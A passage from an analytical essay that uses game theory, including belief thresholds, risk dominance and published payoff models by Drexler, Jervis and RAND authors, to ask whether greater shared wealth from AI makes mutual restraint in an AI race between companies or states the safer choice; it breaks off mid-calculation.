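# Can greater shared abundance alone make mutual AI restraint risk dominant?

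## The race as a game and the belief threshold for restraint

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each develop more capable AI faster than they think safe, because each expects a rival to overtake it otherwise. Racing means developing faster than a jointly accepted safe pace, with fewer precautions. Restraint means keeping to that pace, or pausing. A race puts everyone in danger, since an AI system that escapes its developers' control could harm the loser along with the winner. The prize, if development goes well, is advanced AI that could cure diseases and make whole economies far richer. This total wealth, the shared abundance, might be large enough for both sides of a two-sided race to prosper.

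A larger shared abundance could increase the reward for mutual restraint, since each side would have more to lose by spoiling it. It could also increase the temptation to race and the penalty for misplaced trust, because a side that races alone and wins may take most of the same wealth, while a side that holds back alone may get little of it. It isn't obvious which of the three grows fastest, so a big enough abundance might or might not make mutual restraint the safer choice without treaties or inspectors. The question became practical on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that leaders at OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours.

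### Four payoffs

Suppose two sides each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. This greatly simplifies a contest that runs for years, but it leaves each side only four outcomes to weigh. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has standard letters for these outcomes. The table gives the payoff to the side that picks the row.

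| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | R | S |
| Race | T | P |

R is each side's payoff when both restrain. T is the payoff to a side that races alone, which gains a lead but also risks a disaster. P is each side's payoff when both race, with some chance of winning and a similar risk of disaster. S is the payoff to a side that restrains alone, which falls behind and can still suffer from the other side's accident.

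S is the payoff that worries people who would otherwise like to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In his own call for pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly worries that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese companies, the Chinese will pull ahead.

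A payoff here measures how much a side values an outcome, with the risks averaged in, rather than a sum of money. If racing carries a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, that chance has already lowered T and P.

The analysis below depends mainly on two differences between the payoffs. R − T, the loss from breaking restraint, is what a side loses by racing against a rival that restrains. P − S, the lone restrainer's loss, is what a side loses by restraining against a rival that races.

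### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The order of the four payoffs determines which game the two sides are playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the order for a prisoner's dilemma as T > R > P > S. In its example, two bank robbers are held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing whether or not the other confesses, yet both would get lighter sentences if both kept silent than if both confessed. If racing takes the place of confessing, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, though both would prefer joint restraint.

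If R rises above T, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which R is the highest payoff, S is the lowest, and T and P lie between them in either order. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a deer only together but can each catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives a hunter 4 for a shared deer, 3 for a hare whatever the other hunter does, and 0 for waiting for a deer alone. It is best to hunt deer if the other hunter does, and hare if he doesn't. Hunting deer together and each hunting hare are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing course alone. Some writers call this an assurance game, because each hunter lacks assurance that the other will hunt deer.

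Writers on AI disagree about which of these games describes the race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organization RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the highest growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma it attributes to advocates of racing, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is preferable and achievable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, argues that the game depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. When that probability is low, T exceeds R and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Past a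 crossover point, it becomes a stag hunt.

Both camps tend to overlook the possibility that neither side wants mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses round-by-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Without the risk of disaster, both sides do better in a joint race than under joint safety, so they lose nothing by failing to agree on restraint. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. The experiment turns the game into a dilemma by adding a risk that builds up over the rounds. Joint safety has the higher total payoff once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent.

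### The belief that makes restraint worthwhile

In a stag hunt the right choice depends on what the rival will do, and a side usually doesn't know. Let q be the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. Its expected payoffs are then

restraint: qR + (1 − q)S

racing: qT + (1 − q)P

Restraint is the better choice when the first line exceeds the second. Moving the terms in q to one side and the terms in 1 − q to the other gives

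q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S)

On the left is the cost of breaking restraint, weighted by the chance that the rival restrains. On the right is the lone restrainer's loss, weighted by the chance that the rival races. Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting q gives

q × [(R − T) + (P − S)] > P − S

and dividing by the bracket, which is positive in a stag hunt, gives the belief threshold:

q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

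A side that thinks its rival's restraint more likely than q* should restrain. Below q* it should race.

In a base example, R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0. A side that breaks joint restraint loses 10 − 8 = 2, and a side that restrains alone loses 4 − 0 = 4, so q* = 4 / (2 + 4) = 0.67. A side that knows nothing about its rival and assumes even odds expects 5 from restraint and (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 from racing, so it should race. If it is 80 percent sure that the rival will restrain, it expects 8 from restraint and 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 from racing, so it should restrain. Although each side gets 10 from joint restraint and only 4 from a joint race, each needs to be two-thirds sure of the other before restraint makes sense. Skyrms's payoffs for the deer hunt give a higher threshold, 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75.

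Once T exceeds R, no belief about the rival can make restraint the better choice. Suppose T in the base example rises from 8 to 12. Racing now gains a side 2 if it is sure its rival will show restraint, 4 if it is sure its rival will race, and something in between for any other belief. The formula gives 4 / (−2 + 4) = 2, which is not a possible probability. In the experiment's Deadlock payoffs, both gaps equal 1.4 in racing's favor, so racing is ahead by 1.4 at every belief. When T equals R, q* = 1, so even a side certain of its rival's restraint is only indifferent. Abundance therefore has to leave R above T before a side's trust in its rival can matter.

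Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1 and supposes that after every round there is a 60 percent chance of another. Each player either always defects or retaliates, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. Two retaliators get an expected total of 7.5 each, while a defector gets 7 against a retaliator, who gets 4. Two defectors get 5 each. These totals make the repeated game a stag hunt with a threshold of (5 − 4) / ((7.5 − 7) + (5 − 4)) = 0.67, the same as in the base example. A player therefore does better by retaliating than by always defecting only if the other player is more than about 67 percent likely to be a retaliator too.

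*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds something similar in a model of AI development in which two firms continuously adjust their speed and observe each other's. If the risk from outrunning safety research is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. If the risk is high, the reverse holds. In a middle range both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and which one the firms reach depends on what they expect of each other.

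*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. In the formula, high trust is a high q, and each of the other four lowers q*: a larger shared gain from cooperation raises R, less exposure to unreciprocated cooperation raises S, a smaller advantage from cheating lowers T, and a larger shared loss from mutual defection lowers P. The abundance argument concerns the shared gain, but the same wealth may also change the other three payoffs.

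The order of the payoffs in a published table is enough to tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, but q* depends on the sizes of the gaps between them. *Against racing to AGI* cautions against putting much weight on its numbers beyond their ordering, so its tables can show which game each view implies but can't support a threshold.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

A stag hunt has two equilibria, so predicting behavior requires some way to choose between them. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every side more than the other one does. In a stag hunt, joint restraint is always payoff dominant because R exceeds P.

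Risk dominance compares how much a side loses by leaving each equilibrium on its own. As van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, put it for two players, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of these deviation losses. A side that leaves joint restraint alone loses R − T, and a side that leaves a joint race alone loses P − S. When both sides have the same payoffs, restraint is risk dominant if (R − T)² is larger than (P − S)². Both differences are positive in a stag hunt, so this is the same as

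R − T > P − S

The condition can be rearranged as R + S > T + P. Half of each side is the expected payoff of restraint and of racing, respectively, for a side that gives its rival a 50 percent chance of restraint, so the risk-dominant choice is also the best one for that side. Restraint is therefore risk dominant exactly when q* is below one half. This also follows from the formula, since q* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)] is below one half only if P − S is smaller than R − T.

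In the base example, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 for restraint and 4 × 4 = 16 for racing, so racing is risk dominant even though restraint is payoff dominant. Van Damme and Carlsson give a more extreme example, a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger also accepts and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both of you gain if you both accept, but the belief threshold for accepting is 90,000 / (10,000 + 90,000) = 0.9. They expect that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk to the stranger.

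Real rivals rarely have identical payoffs, and then the products matter in their own right. Suppose one side loses 6 by breaking restraint and 2 by restraining alone, and the other side keeps the base example's 2 and 4. Restraint is now risk dominant, because 6 × 2 = 12 exceeds 2 × 4 = 8. The second side still needs to be two-thirds sure of the first, but the first needs only 2 / (6 + 2) = 0.25. In general restraint is risk dominant when the two thresholds add up to less than one. The symmetric case is simpler and serves for most of the argument about abundance. (Harsanyi and Selten themselves ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, and whether a threshold below one half is enough to expect restraint is a dispute of its own.)

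### What growing stakes do to the threshold

Divide the top and bottom of the formula by P − S:

q* = 1 / (1 + (R − T) / (P − S))

The threshold q* depends only on the ratio of the loss from breaking restraint to the lone restrainer's loss. As the stakes grow, q* falls only if the first loss grows by a larger percentage than the second. If both grow by the same percentage, q* does not change, however large the payoffs become. In every row below except the first, joint restraint has a much higher payoff than in the base example.

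| Change | R | T | P | S | R − T | P − S | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Only R rises | 16 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| R and T rise by the same amount | 16 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Every payoff doubles | 20 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Cost of breaking restraint doubles, lone restrainer's loss rises by half | 16 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.60 |
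| Cost of breaking restraint rises by half, lone restrainer's loss doubles | 16 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0.73 |

The hopeful argument assumes the case in the "only R rises" row, where the threshold drops by half and restraint becomes risk dominant. In the other rows, some of the new wealth also reaches a lone racer or the winner of a joint race. In this table alone, thresholds at an R of 16 range from 0.33 to 0.73.

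A lower threshold doesn't by itself make restraint risk dominant. In the fifth row, q* falls to 0.60, and racing is still the better choice at even odds. To bring q* below one half from the base example, with the lone restrainer's loss still at 4, the cost of breaking restraint has to rise from 2 to more than 4. If the lone restrainer's loss doubles to 8, that cost has to rise to more than 8.

The question is whether greater shared abundance, with nothing else changed, raises R − T by a larger percentage than P − S, and by enough to overtake it. The answer depends on how much of the extra wealth a lone racer captures, how much reaches a lone restrainer anyway, and how much each side values more wealth when it already has plenty.

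### A joint pause and a joint safe pace

How abundance affects the payoffs depends first on which kind of restraint the two sides agree to. A joint pause stops development, so both sides forgo the abundance while the pause lasts. Joint development at a safe pace still yields the abundance, but later than a race without accidents would. R is therefore very different in the two cases.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's speed ranges from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed between the two. If two firms keep pace with the threshold, they run no risk of disaster and their profits keep growing, whereas if they pause, their profits stay constant.

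To illustrate the size of the difference with their payoff formula, suppose future profits are discounted at 10 percent a year, profits grow by 6 percent a year when both firms go at full speed, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 3 percent a year under joint pacing, which is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.03) = 14.3 years of current profit to each firm. A permanent joint pause is worth 1 / 0.10 = 10 years. A ten-year pause followed by development at the threshold's speed is worth 11.6 years, with 6.3 from the pause and 5.3 from what follows.

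If AI becomes more lucrative, so that full speed brings 9 percent growth instead of 6, the value of joint pacing rises 27 percent, to 1 / (0.10 − 0.045) = 18.2. The value of a ten-year pause rises 12 percent, to 13.0, and the value of a permanent pause stays at 10. Under a permanent pause, extra abundance adds nothing to R, but it can still add to T, because a side that breaks the pause alone goes on to build the AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models this kind of restraint, in which R is zero if neither side builds, however large the winner's prize.

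People who want to slow AI development disagree about whether to pause it. Amodei's September essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants development slow enough to be safe. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. His plan keeps the abundance in R but delays it, and a rival that kept racing through the pause could reach it first.

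## The case that abundance makes restraint the safer choice

When both sides develop AI at a safe pace, whether abundance makes restraint the safer choice depends on how much more one side could gain by racing alone. The most developed argument that this extra gain would be small comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, who presented it in a 2018 talk in London and wrote it up in 2024 as *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title combines "utopia" with "Pareto-preferred", the economists' term for an outcome that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

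### A thousandfold expansion

Drexler starts with two actors who divide a fixed stock of resources, so one's gain is the other's loss. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but each has a strong incentive to take most of it. If the total grows a thousandfold, he argues, the difference between a 50 percent and a 90 percent share becomes small compared with the gain from having any large share.

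Drexler measures value by the logarithm of a side's holdings, which reflects that extra wealth matters less to those who already have more. Every doubling is therefore worth the same. He draws the cases as curves, and the table gives numbers for them when two sides start with 0.5 each. The figure in brackets is the change in value from today, in natural logarithms.

| One side's share | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
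|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.75 (+0.41) | 500 (+6.91) |
| 90 percent | 1.35 (+0.99) | 900 (+7.50) |
| 10 percent | 0.15 (−1.20) | 100 (+5.30) |

If the total grows by half, an equal split is worth 0.41 to each side, and taking 90 percent instead adds another 0.59, which is more than the gain from sharing. If the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90 percent still adds 0.59, but the equal split is now worth 6.91, about twelve times as much. Growth also changes the outcome for the side left with 10 percent. In the first case it has less than a third of its starting amount, and in the second it has two hundred times its starting amount.

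Drexler said in the talk that "greed brings risk", because a side that tries to take nearly everything creates a conflict that it might lose. Suppose an attempt to take 90 percent either succeeds or leaves the side with only what it has today. When the total grows by half, the attempt beats a certain equal split if its chance of success is above 0.41 / 0.99, or 41 percent. When the total grows a thousandfold, the chance must be above 6.91 / 7.50, or 92 percent, so the highest risk of failure the side should accept falls from 59 percent to 8 percent. It should accept even less if failure means a war that also destroys what it already has.

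Others now share Drexler's premise about wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, foresees "radical abundance" and a golden era of discovery in ten to fifteen years. His forecast is about total wealth and leaves open who would get it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects abundance with peace, suggesting that scarcity "might largely disappear as a source of conflict", though a footnote cites a forthcoming paper by Jens Jørund Tyssedal on why AI cannot end scarcity. The same passage says that advanced AI could help countries monitor arms agreements and bind themselves to promises. Those benefits would make restraint less risky even if nobody became richer.

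### From shares to payoffs

The simplest way to put Drexler's argument into the base example is to add 10 to R and leave the other payoffs alone. R is then 20, T is 8, P is 4 and S is 0. A side that breaks joint restraint loses 20 − 8 = 12, and a lone restrainer still loses 4, so

q* = 4 / (12 + 4) = 0.25

The threshold falls from 0.67 to well below one half, so abundance alone makes restraint risk dominant. *Against racing to AGI* contains a similar step, in which the value of not racing rises from 3 to 5 once cooperation becomes feasible, but its reason is that cooperation lowers the risks, not that it brings more wealth.

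Adding to R alone favors restraint more than Drexler's account does, since in his account a lone winner ends up slightly ahead of a cooperator. If a lone racer in the example also gained 8 of the extra 10, net of the risks it runs, T would be 16 and q* would be 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. Restraint would then have no advantage at even odds.

Drexler's May 2025 article *Coercive Cooperation* includes a payoff table in which two great powers each choose between cooperation and domination. Mutual cooperation is worth 95 to each. If only one side seeks domination, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both seek it, each faces "±100?", a gamble that Drexler leaves open. By cooperation he means redirecting the competition toward defensive weapons, not slowing it down, so the choice differs somewhat from the one between restraint and racing. But the gap of only 5 between winning and mutual cooperation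 comes directly from his argument about abundance.

Drexler writes that rational, informed states with mutual confidence would cooperate given these payoffs. Taken literally, the payoffs don't support this. A side that is certain its rival will cooperate still gets 5 more by seeking domination. If the open gamble averages out to zero, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, because a side whose rival seeks domination also gets 100 more by doing the same.

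The argument can still work once the risk of racing is taken into account. A side gets the 100 only if it wins, and in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, also from May 2025, Drexler gives reasons to doubt that any side can count on winning. Neither side knows what the other has developed or stolen, or how AI weapons would perform in a real war. A side that believed it was losing might also do something desperate. One of his examples is a nuclear explosion at high altitude, which could destroy electronics, including data centers, for hundreds of kilometers around without directly harming people. A nuclear power might gamble that its enemy would retaliate only in kind.

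Suppose a lone racer has a probability p of ending up with −100 instead of 100. T becomes 100 − 200p, which is below 95 once p exceeds 2.5 percent. Abundance has made the winner's extra payoff so small that even a modest risk outweighs it, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

The threshold in that stag hunt is still high. If p is 10 percent, T is 80, so a side loses 15 by breaking joint cooperation and 100 by cooperating alone. That gives q* = 100 / (15 + 100) = 0.87. q* falls below one half only if p exceeds 52.5 percent. A worse joint race would lower q* more. If the race's average payoff were −80 instead of zero, the loss from cooperating alone would fall to 20, and q* would be 20 / (15 + 20) = 0.57 at the same 10 percent risk. So on Drexler's numbers, abundance can make cooperation an equilibrium, but each side still needs considerable confidence in the other. He accepts this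 in a note, saying that any path to shared security must include confidence-building measures.

### One large decision or many small ones

Drexler addresses a difficulty with the table of shares in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Under a pure logarithmic function, moving from a 50 to a 90 percent share is worth 0.59 however rich the two sides become. The temptation to take the larger share therefore shrinks only relative to the growing gain from a fair split.

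Drexler thinks the temptation itself also shrinks. He imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. In one scenario this person can keep the $100,000 or double it. In the other, the choice is between $100 million and $200 million. A logarithmic function gives both doublings the same value, but Drexler expects most people to be far more eager to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which a person looks at it. He therefore judges the thousandfold expansion from today's position, as though decision-makers faced it in a single step. A series of small decisions, he adds, would be a different matter. (How well any particular function describes the preferences of governments and companies is a separate question.)

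The argument depends heavily on this assumption. If the total grows by half each round, it takes about seventeen rounds to reach a thousand times its starting size. A side that looks only one round ahead always faces the payoffs in the left-hand column of the table, where an equal split is worth 0.41 and a successful grab adds 0.59. As long as such a side can grab 90 percent in a single round, it is strongly tempted every time and never weighs the grab against the whole expansion.

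The argument also depends on what decision-makers believe about the future. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said that governments could not yet seriously discuss expansion on this scale. He wanted researchers and unofficial diplomats to prepare draft agreements and scenarios in advance, so that when AI made the abundance visible, "everyone knowing that everyone else knows" would favor cooperation. In the game, this preparation raises q. If a side is almost sure that its rival still thinks in terms of a fixed stock, its q will be below even a threshold of 0.25.

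### Status, power and security

Drexler concedes that competition for resources is only one cause of conflict. Some of what people want is relative, like being the richest, and no amount of growth can give that to everyone. He thinks very large growth would make this rivalry easier to bear, since everyone could have a high standard of living even with great inequality. In the talk he imagined a future in which billionaires stay at the top and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

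He is less hopeful about the desire for power over others, which he calls "problematic" even in a world of abundance. For a government that wants to dominate its rival, the value of doing so doesn't shrink as both countries get richer, so T may rise as fast as R. In a note to *Coercive Cooperation* he admits that the small gap between 95 and 100 is based on material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national territory.

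Security affects S. A country with a tenth of a vast total would be rich by today's standards, but the country with the other nine tenths could use them to attack it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later overview of his articles, Drexler writes, "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." He claims there that abundance can blunt the incentive for existential gambles, but he doesn't claim that it can end competition.

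Drexler's answer to the security problem is that abundance would also let each side build better defenses. Advanced AI could design and mass-produce weapons that are useful only for defense, along with inspection systems that let each side confirm this without learning the other's secrets. If these systems worked, a side that restrained alone would be safe from a stronger rival, and S would rise. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, however, Drexler expects large-scale deployment of verifiable defenses to come last among the capabilities he lists, because it depends on secure software, the inspection systems and very productive factories. He therefore allows for an early period of competition and a late turn toward defense. A side choosing between restraint and racing in that early period can't yet rely on these defenses.

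### Shared upside is one factor of five

The five factors from Askell and colleagues give a fuller picture of what wealth would have to change. The political scientist Robert Jervis listed nearly the same factors four decades earlier in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), an essay on why states that want peace still arm against each other. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of greater abundance on each factor.

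| Askell and colleagues | Jervis | In the game | Effect of greater abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Larger gains from mutual cooperation | Higher R | Helps if both sides develop AI safely |
| Low exposure | Smaller cost of cooperating with a side that defects | Higher S | Helps only if a lone restrainer keeps a share and stays safe |
| Low advantage | Smaller gains from exploiting the other side | Lower T | Hurts, since there is more for a lone racer to take |
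| Shared downside | Larger cost of mutual noncooperation | Lower P | Could go either way: a winner gets more, and a disaster destroys more |
| High trust | Stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate | Higher q | Helps indirectly, since a rival with more to gain from cooperating is likelier to cooperate |

Only the "shared upside" row favors restraint directly, and it isn't the most powerful one. In the base example, adding 10 to R lowered q* to 0.25. Raising S from 0 to 3.33 has the same effect, because a lone restrainer then loses only 0.67 and q* = 0.67 / (2 + 0.67) = 0.25. In this example, protecting a lone restrainer is therefore about three times as effective per unit as adding to the shared reward. If S reaches 4, the threshold is zero and a side can restrain without any trust in its rival, whereas raising R can never bring the threshold to zero.

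Jervis wrote that the fear of being exploited "most strongly drives the security dilemma". A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to go after the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, whereas well-fed hunters can wait and see. This supports the case for abundance, as long as the wealth also reaches a party that restrains alone. Jervis described the American debate over the hydrogen bomb in the same terms. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. The two camps disagreed about S, the payoff from holding back alone, so a larger shared reward for holding back would not have settled the matter.

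Jervis gave examples for and against the idea that shared economic gains can prevent conflict. When Ethiopia asked for a guarantee that a neighboring French territory would not join a hostile alliance after independence, a spokesman replied that the railway between them was guarantee enough, because the territory couldn't do without the revenue. But for states with large and varied economies, Jervis thought, the gains from trade are "rarely if ever sufficient to prevent war". Economic ties among the great powers did not prevent the First World War, and the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second.

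Large shared gains can even give one side leverage, because a partner that can credibly threaten to end a valuable relationship can demand concessions for staying in it. Charles de Gaulle did this when he threatened to break up the Common Market. Jervis expected statesmen who understood this to be wary of becoming too dependent on one another. He also advised states to increase the other side's gains from cooperation, but only if those gains would not strengthen the other side so much that it became more of a threat. That condition would be hard to meet with wealth from AI, since the same systems can serve both an economy and an army.

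Askell and colleagues are closer to Drexler on one point: they list "an unwarranted focus on relative gains and losses" among the misconceptions they want to correct. A company or country that cared only about its absolute wealth would find a 90 percent share less tempting. But Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when winning an AI race is worth much more than losing it, because a large gap increases both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated. Growth in total wealth widens that gap unless the loser's share is protected.

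Jervis and Drexler differ most on the size of the decision. Jervis recommended breaking a large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can check whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it hasn't. Drexler's comparison of shares works best when both sides see the whole expansion as one decision, which leaves them no chance to test each other on smaller stakes. But he agrees in *Coercive Cooperation* that any realistic path to mutual security must be incremental. Small steps help only if neither side can gain much from a single breach. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a game played only once, because a company that leaps ahead may have no reason to fear what its rivals do next.

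## The case that a larger prize strengthens the race just as fast

The hopeful version of the base example adds 10 to R alone, which assumes that new wealth reaches the two sides only if both restrain. Skeptics of the abundance argument answer that advanced AI is valuable to whoever builds it, so a larger prize also raises T and P, and the belief threshold stays the same or rises.

In the base example, q* stays at 0.67 if R and T both gain 10, or if all four payoffs double, because the ratio of the two losses doesn't change.

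The threshold can also rise. Suppose the larger prize adds 10 to each side's payoff from joint restraint, 8 to a lone racer's payoff, an average of 6 to each side's payoff in a joint race, and nothing to a lone restrainer's payoff. Now R = 20, T = 16, P = 10 and S = 0. A side that breaks joint restraint loses 4, twice as much as before, but a side that restrains alone loses 10 compared with racing, two and a half times as much as before. The threshold is therefore q* = 10 / (4 + 10) = 0.71.

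These increases are invented, and a defender of the abundance argument could pick more favorable ones. Published models of AI races leave less freedom to choose the numbers, because they calculate the four payoffs from the chance of winning, the value of winning and the harm that racing does.

### A prize for coming first

The simplest of these models is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each chooses either a baseline pace (restraint) or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk (racing). The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B because it can adopt the technology later. Countries that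 choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers loss of control over the AI, its misuse for weapons and conflict between great powers.

The payoffs are

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

The cost c appears in S because a lone restrainer also suffers from its rival's haste. Abraham and colleagues compare c with (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the extra chance of being first that a country gains by accelerating, multiplied by the extra value of being first. If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they call the result a coordination game, and it is a stag hunt in the sense used here. Their appendix derives this boundary and goes no further, so it contains no belief threshold.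 But one follows from their payoffs in two subtractions:

R − T = c − (0.5 − x)(A − B)

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The two losses add up to c, and therefore

q* = (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

The total wealth, A + B, has dropped out, leaving the gap between coming first and coming second to be compared with the harm. The table holds x = 0.3 and c = 20 fixed and changes only the prize.

| Prize | A | B | R | T | P | S | R − T | P − S | q* |
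|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 60 | 80 | 68 | 60 | 52 | 12 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 100 added to A and B | 200 | 160 | 180 | 168 | 160 | 152 | 12 | 8 | 0.40 |
| A and B doubled | 200 | 120 | 160 | 156 | 140 | 124 | 4 | 16 | 0.80 |
| A and B tripled | 300 | 180 | 240 | 244 | 220 | 196 | −4 | 24 | none |

With the starting values, restraint is already risk dominant. Adding 100 to both prizes leaves each country's incentives unchanged, because it receives this wealth whether it comes first or second. Doubling both prizes raises the payoff from joint restraint from 80 to 160 but also doubles the gap between first and second, so each country must now be 80 percent sure that the other will show restraint. Tripling them makes T larger than R, so no amount of trust is enough. Restraint stops being risk dominant once both prizes have grown by 25 percent, and the stag hunt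 ends once they reach two and a half times their starting size, far short of Drexler's thousandfold expansion.

This result depends on c staying at 20. Abraham and colleagues note that their model leaves out any link between rewards and costs, and if c doubled along with the prizes, q* would stay at 0.4. They also assume that one racer causes as much harm as two. If a joint race harmed each country by 4 more than a lone race, the threshold would start at (8 − 4) / (12 + 4) = 0.25 instead of 0.4, and doubling the prizes would raise it to (16 − 4) / (4 + 12) = 0.75. Tripling the prizes would still produce a prisoner's dilemma, because the extra harm of a joint race doesn't affect R or T.

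### Watching the rival for longer

Assuming that each country chooses only once, without seeing its rival's choice, may be too pessimistic. Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, where p is the probability that it does not arrive in a given round. A country can keep to the baseline pace until its rival accelerates and then accelerate permanently, much as Skyrms's retaliators do.

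Suppose that the countries earn the same income before AGI at either pace. Against a retaliator, a country that always accelerates has an advantage for one round only, and the advantage matters only if AGI arrives in that round. The gain from racing first shrinks by a factor of 1 − p, while the harm is as large as before, because AGI eventually comes out of an accelerated race. The same subtractions then give

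q* = (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

Here q is the probability that the rival is a retaliator rather than a country that always accelerates. If p is 0.9, the starting values give a threshold of 0.1 × 8 / 20 = 0.04, so almost any trust is enough. Observation therefore makes restraint much easier, provided each country notices the other's acceleration within a round. But the threshold is still proportional to the prize. It reaches one half when the prizes are 12.5 times their starting size, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma at 25 times their starting size.

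Income earned before AGI arrives has the opposite effect. Abraham and colleagues find that stable cooperation is possible if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if two countries at the baseline pace earn more each round than two that accelerate. Steady income from existing AI products could therefore support restraint, because a country that races puts that income at risk. In their model, the wealth that undermines cooperation is a one-time prize for reaching AGI, most of which goes to the country that gets there first.

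### A prize measured against a catastrophe

In Abraham and colleagues' model, racing always causes a harm c. A ratio of prize to harm also appears in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), where the harm is only a possibility. The paper models two states that can race toward superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field, or pause to maximize safety. A pausing state may still win. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from the catastrophe in the same units, so C = 4 means that the catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good.

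Suppose two states are equally capable, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and the parameter for technological uncertainty is 0.1, a value Roussel and colleagues use in one of their examples. Racing against a pausing rival then raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. According to their formulas, pausing is worthwhile when C is above 1.59 if the rival also pauses, but only when C is above 8.86 if the rival races. The game is a stag hunt when C is between those two values.

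They give thresholds for C and none for beliefs, but their payoff formula supplies both. At C = 4:

R = 0.5

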